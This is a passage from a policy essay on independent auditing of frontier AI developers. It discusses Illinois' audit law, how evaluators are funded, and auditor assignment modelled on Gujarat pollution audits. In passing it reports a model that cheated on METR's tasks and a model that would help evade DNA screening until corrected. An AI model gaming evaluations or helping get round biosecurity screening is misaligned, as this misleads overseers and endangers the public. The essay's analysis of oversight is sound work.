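Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

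Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* describes an audit of a developer's compliance, including whether it keeps its own safety commitments. A company that promised "appropriate testing" would pass more easily than one that promised 3,000 runs without a failure. The audit could therefore encourage vague commitments unless the state also set a minimum standard.

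The developer also hires the auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The law requires the auditor to be independent, but a strict auditor could still lose the next year's contract.

Fines under the Illinois law can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). If a delayed launch would cost a company $50 million, a $1 million fine would not deter it from breaking the law even if it were certain to be caught, though bad publicity, lawsuits and lost customers might. Illinois could also learn from the Gujarat factories, which cut pollution mainly where honest reports would bring severe penalties.

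OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI also backed a separate proposal for mandatory third-party reviews. Their support suggests that large developers can tolerate outside audits. They may also prefer one predictable requirement to many different ones, and they can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals can.

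### Evaluators with other sources of money

Governments can fund evaluators, as Britain does with the UK AI Security Institute. Public funding removes the usual financial conflict of interest, but evaluators still need a developer's permission to test its models. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also be reluctant to criticize them.

Donors can also pay evaluators. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI is mainly a think tank that wants to establish standards for audits and make them universal. According to Fortune, it was founded on the idea that AI companies shouldn't evaluate their own systems.

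AVERI accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Credits are a milder form of support because an institute that lost them could still buy access to any publicly sold model. AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to The Decoder. But they may also own shares in the companies AVERI discusses, so it's unclear which way their donations would bias AVERI, if at all.

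Brundage wants auditors to examine whole companies as well as individual models. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he defines an audit as checking developers' claims about safety and security and comparing their systems and practices with relevant standards. Such an audit would cover problems that a test of one finished model could miss, such as a rushed safety team or weak security around experiments.

AVERI set out its case in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and the safety-testing company UL Solutions, all of which could gain work or influence if audits became compulsory. Their experience qualifies them well to design an auditing system, but a government should not let them decide alone how much auditing it needs.

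AVERI hopes that insurers and business customers will insist on audits if no law requires them. An insurer has a strong interest in an accurate audit before it sells a policy, since it will pay for what the auditor missed. But insurers care about harms that lead to claims, and some of the worst possible harms from AI would fall on people who could never bring a claim.

### How far the comparison with pollution goes

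AI evaluations are harder to check than pollution readings because evaluators often disagree about what to measure and how to score it. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment at the same pipe, and although the factory's discharge may have changed, everyone agrees on the units. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated cheating, and no second evaluator could have shown which figure was right.

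AI tests are in some respects easier to repeat than tests of wastewater, which nobody can sample again once it has flowed into a river. A developer can preserve the exact version of the model that an evaluator tested, and the evaluator can save every transcript so that a second reader can grade the same run.

Repeat tests would still need careful rules. OpenAI, for example, corrected GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio reported that the model would help evade DNA screening. A checker who tested only the new version would have wrongly concluded that SecureBio had made a mistake, so the developer would have to keep the old version available until the check was finished.

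Another difficulty is that AI evaluators run few tests. Gujarat's auditors filed more than 13,000 readings in two years, enough to reveal a pattern of small lies. Suppose an AI evaluator adds 5 points to every safety rating to please developers, and each rating, including those from repeat tests by an honest evaluator, also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. An 80% chance of detecting the inflation would require about 10 repeat tests. If the evaluator rated four models a year, those would take 12.5 years to accumulate with 20% of its tests repeated, or 2.5 years with all of them repeated.

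Paying evaluators for accuracy could also do harm where nobody knows the right answer. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a checker, an evaluator who found a danger the checker had missed would lose money. Raters likewise have an incentive to guess what a reviewer will like. A safer version would limit the bonus to things a second person can verify, such as whether the evaluator ran the agreed number of tests and recorded the results correctly.

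Random assignment doesn't require a perfect measure of accuracy. In the earlier example of five honest evaluators who differ in strictness, a developer that always invited the most lenient one gained 4.7 points on average. Assigning an evaluator at random would reduce the expected gain to zero.

Random assignment needs several capable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment, but very few organisations can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A randomly chosen newcomer might miss more than a lenient expert would. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods used to evaluate them, according to *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026).

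As a partial answer for complicated industries, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year. An AI evaluator appointed for three years could learn how a company works without worrying about whether the company would renew its contract. The regulator would also have to choose the next evaluator, or the current one would start to worry about renewal in the third year.

### Security, delay and the price of a common pool

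A developer has good reasons to be careful about who gets access to its models. A model without its safeguards is dangerous if someone misuses it, and each additional copy increases the risk of theft. If a regulator chose the evaluator, the developer would have to trust people it had not selected.

The EU code partly addresses this. Evaluators must have security procedures and agree to protect trade secrets. They can run post-release tests on the developer's premises or on hardware it supplies, so the model need not leave the developer's control. Testing on the developer's systems could expose the questions to the company, but the code forbids it from storing or analysing them without the evaluator's permission. A regulator could keep these protections and let developers reject an assigned evaluator for a stated security reason, while preventing them from rejecting evaluators until they get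 a lenient one.

Delay is the other practical objection. Twenty business days is four weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after its predecessor. Releases would slow noticeably if each finished model had to wait for a full outside test. Evaluators can avoid much of this delay by starting during training and repeating the most important tests on the final version. A standing appointment would also help, because nobody would have to negotiate a contract in the last month. Some delay would remain, but it would be worthwhile for a model with a serious undiscovered fault.

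Trade groups also raised other complaints about the Illinois bill, including its effects on liability, standards and open-source work. A small open-source team that gives its model away may have no revenue to pay an auditor. A common fund could cover the cost.

A pool need not be very expensive. Suppose regulators wanted outside tests of 30 advanced models a year, at $1 million per test, with a second evaluator repeating every test. This would cost $60 million a year, less than Arena's annualised revenue in June 2026. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the shortage of qualified people would probably be a bigger obstacle than cost.

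How the pool collected its money would matter more. If developers paid a fee for each test, they would have reason to argue for fewer tests. If they contributed voluntarily, the largest could threaten to leave after a bad report. A compulsory charge based on revenue would avoid both problems, since a developer would owe the same amount whatever the evaluators found.
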